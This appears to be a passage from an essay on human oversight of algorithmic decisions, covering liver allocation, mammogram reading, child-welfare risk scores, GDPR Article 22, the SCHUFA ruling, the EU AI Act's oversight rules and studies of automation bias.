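| A | 60% | 4 | 2 months |
| B | 25% | 15 | 5 months |
| C | 20% | 9 | 20 months |

Of three patients who could receive a donated liver, A should get it if the sickest patient comes first, B if the aim is to gain the most years of life, and C if the longest wait counts most. Better predictions would make the estimates of urgency and years gained more accurate but would not settle which criterion matters most. Software that ranked B first would be applying a principle that A could reasonably dispute, and the ranking alone would not adequately justify the decision to A.

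A woman who has a mammogram either has cancer or doesn't, and a biopsy or the next few years will usually show which. She should still get an explanation and be able to ask for a second opinion, but above all she needs the right answer.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. This is a reason to look for a more accurate procedure, which may or may not involve people judging before they see the AI's suggestion.

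The best arrangement might not involve a person and an AI working together. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely best to give it to a radiologist with AI advice.

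| Premise or conclusion | Allocating the liver | Reading the mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| There is no agreed standard of correctness | True of priority, false of survival | False of whether there is cancer |
| People should get reasons and a chance to contest | True, and the reasons must include the principle | True, mainly through a second opinion or more tests |
| Advice influences those who decide | Plausible | True, at least of some wrong advice |
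| People should deliberate before seeing a recommendation | Yes, about priorities | Only if it improves accuracy |

Screening does involve one disputed choice, which is how many healthy women a programme should recall for each extra cancer it finds. Deferral rules based on penalties raise the same issue, because somebody has to set the penalties. A screening programme can deliberate about that choice once and still use the most accurate procedure to read each scan.

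### Objections to deliberating first

Deliberation takes time, and delay can hurt people. A donated liver usually remains usable for only hours, so a committee that met the following week would waste it. Child protection has the same problem on a larger scale. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months, or about 340 a month. If five people discussed each one for half an hour, the meetings would take 850 staff hours a month, roughly the work of five full-time employees.

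Their study also suggests that a county that withheld risk scores to protect legitimacy might leave some children in greater danger. In a randomised evaluation, some supervisors received a risk score with the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later referrals for maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that access widened racial disparities.

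Human judgement is also unequal and inconsistent. Senior or confident members can dominate a discussion, and two committees might choose different patients from the same three. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that race, age, marital status and employment predicted when sentencing decisions departed from an algorithm's advice. Lee, Alvero and colleagues write that after a bail reform in Kentucky, judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

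Discretion can also reduce inequality. In a study of Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, which Lee, Alvero and colleagues also describe, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation would have been 20% with the algorithm alone, but was 9% when workers used their own judgement. But people who defend deliberation as fairer can't assume that it will have this effect.

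The most serious objection is that setting aside a more accurate system leads to more mistakes. If software is right 90% of the time and a panel 80%, relying on the panel means ten more mistakes in every 100 cases. This objection seems decisive for reading mammograms. It also applies to the factual part of allocating a liver, since a committee that wants to save the sickest patient fails by its own standard if it misjudges who is sickest.

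### Deliberating about rules and withholding the verdict

People don't have to discuss every case from the beginning. A transplant service could ask doctors, patients and members of the public to deliberate once about how much urgency, benefit and waiting time should count. It could then publish the rule and let software apply it consistently, in seconds. Patients could contest the rule or the facts about themselves. Minorities could still lose out when the service writes the rule, though proportional statements would help put their views on record. Doctors would also need a way to ask for exceptions, because no rule fits every patient.

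Alternatively, AI could supply facts and arguments without a verdict, as in Miller's evaluative AI. For the liver, software could show the table of predictions, which patient each principle favours, and the best arguments for and against each principle. The committee would then have the accurate predictions without a ranking to defend.

This avoids much of the loss of accuracy, but facts can also influence a discussion. Lee, Alvero and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Green and Chen in which risk scores changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations. A figure like "15 extra years" could likewise distract the committee from something nobody has measured, such as whether a patient is raising children. Committee members could guard against this by agreeing on their priorities before they see the numbers.

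The argument also requires only that a committee deliberate before it sees the AI's recommendation. The committee can then compare the recommendation with its own choice and ask why the two differ. Having already chosen, it may resist good advice, but that drawback is easier to justify when the dispute is about values than when the right answer will eventually be known.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

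Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

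The EU Court of Justice rejected a narrow reading of "solely" that would exclude decision support, where a person has the last word, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to make their payments. After a bank refused OQ a loan, the court had to decide whether SCHUFA had made an automated decision or had only helped the bank make one.

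The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on a factual finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned that companies could get around Article 22 if SCHUFA's score counted only as preparation, as A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR* explains. People would then also lose the right to information about the logic behind an automated decision.

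Under the ruling, how people use a score matters more than who signs the decision. By the same reasoning, a vendor's ranking might count as an automated decision if a firm almost always rejects applicants below a certain score, but a score that admissions officers treat as one consideration among many probably would not. The answer is less clear if people follow the advice 70% of the time. In 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, which could affect how far the ruling reaches.

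### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit and medicine. *Article 14* requires the provider to supply such a system in a form that lets human overseers understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and decide not to use it in a particular case.

The article also requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily remove it. The article doesn't require people to deliberate, or to record a judgement before they see the output.

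The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya quotes, the check exists because a wrong match can do serious harm. National or EU lawmakers can waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

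This check is meant to improve accuracy, so it works less well if both people make the same mistake. They are more likely to do so because both start from the match the machine proposed.

These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives 2 August 2028. Hiring software therefore falls under the 2027 date and most software that reads scans under the 2028 date, but the GDPR already applies to both.

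### Formal authority and a real opportunity to disagree

A person has formal authority if the rules let her overrule the software. To have a real opportunity to decide otherwise, she also needs enough time, enough knowledge to question the advice, information beyond the software's output, and confidence that disagreeing won't get her into trouble. The EDPS warns that people may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. The EDPS also recommends that organisations treat a system as automated when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

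Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and identified two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as catching an algorithm's mistakes. The second, which follows from the first, is that requiring human oversight makes faulty or controversial algorithms look safe, so agencies adopt them and can then avoid blame for the harm the algorithms cause. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they were free to disagree with it.

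In a European Commission experiment, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. Discrimination is often visible only across many cases, and each person sees one recommendation at a time, so they may have missed it without being careless. For the same reason, adding a human reviewer is a poor way to catch it.

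In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested mistakes that were easy to see. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an AI. Teachers were told which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out that the fair mark was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. When the fair mark was 8, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points away from it if the 5 was attributed to a colleague and 1.6 if it was attributed to an AI. In the researchers' regression, this distance was 22% larger with the AI label. When the fair mark was 2, the label made no significant difference.

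Teachers who left the harsh mark unchanged would have been off by 3 points. On average, teachers corrected only about half of that error, whoever had supposedly given the mark. This is a poor result for human oversight in general, and the AI label made it only somewhat worse. But the students were fictional, and teachers might take more care with their own.

The evidence against Green comes from people doing their real jobs. The admissions officers did not simply follow the scores, and *Man and machine* reports that judges often override recommendations and that some judges outperform the algorithm. The Northampton County trial shows that a tool can improve outcomes while people keep their discretion. But it compared supervisors who had a score with supervisors who didn't, so the benefit may have come from the score and not from supervisors catching its errors. Green's claim about oversight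 could still be right even though the tool was worth adopting.

There is still little evidence about oversight from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial tasks. Green wants agencies to provide the missing evidence. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review that case through a democratic process. In the liver case, people could contest the principle behind the ranking before it affected any patient.

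An employer can't tell whether staff have a real opportunity to disagree just by counting how often they do. A low rate may mean that the advice is good or that people are afraid to reject it, and a high rate may reflect careful judgement or prejudice. It would be more informative to insert some recommendations that the employer knows to be wrong, as Goulas and colleagues did, and correct any that staff accept before they affect an applicant. The employer should also check whether its process discourages disagreement. If a hiring panel has to write a justification only when it departs from the ranking, its members have a reason to agree even when they have doubts. Asking for written reasons in every case would remove that incentive.
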